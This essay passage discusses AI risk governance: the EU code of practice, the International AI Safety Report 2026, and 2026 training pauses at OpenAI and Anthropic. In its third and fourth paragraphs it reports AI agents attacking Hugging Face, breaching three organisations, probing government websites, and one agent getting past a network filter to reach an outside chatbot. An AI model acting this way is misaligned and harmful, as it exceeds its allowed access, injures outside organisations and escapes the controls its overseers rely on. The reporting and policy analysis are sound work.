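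The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. Developers may give the result as a probability distribution, a score or a phrase such as "unlikely". They judge whether a risk is acceptable using tiers that they define themselves, mainly by what a model can do. The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so two developers could comply while accepting very different risks.

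The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. It describes in words how experts disagree about a loss of control and gives no overall probability of catastrophe. It says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may mean adopting measures that turn out to be useless, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

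OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after specific incidents. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this second pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

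Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The reported reasons for these pauses were incidents and inadequate safeguards, not a probability of catastrophe. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% and someone with 10% can agree that a company should stop an agent from attacking outsiders. But a policy of pausing after incidents protects people only if a failure they can survive comes before one they can't. Companies also have to decide when to resume. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, but did not say how confident it would need to be.
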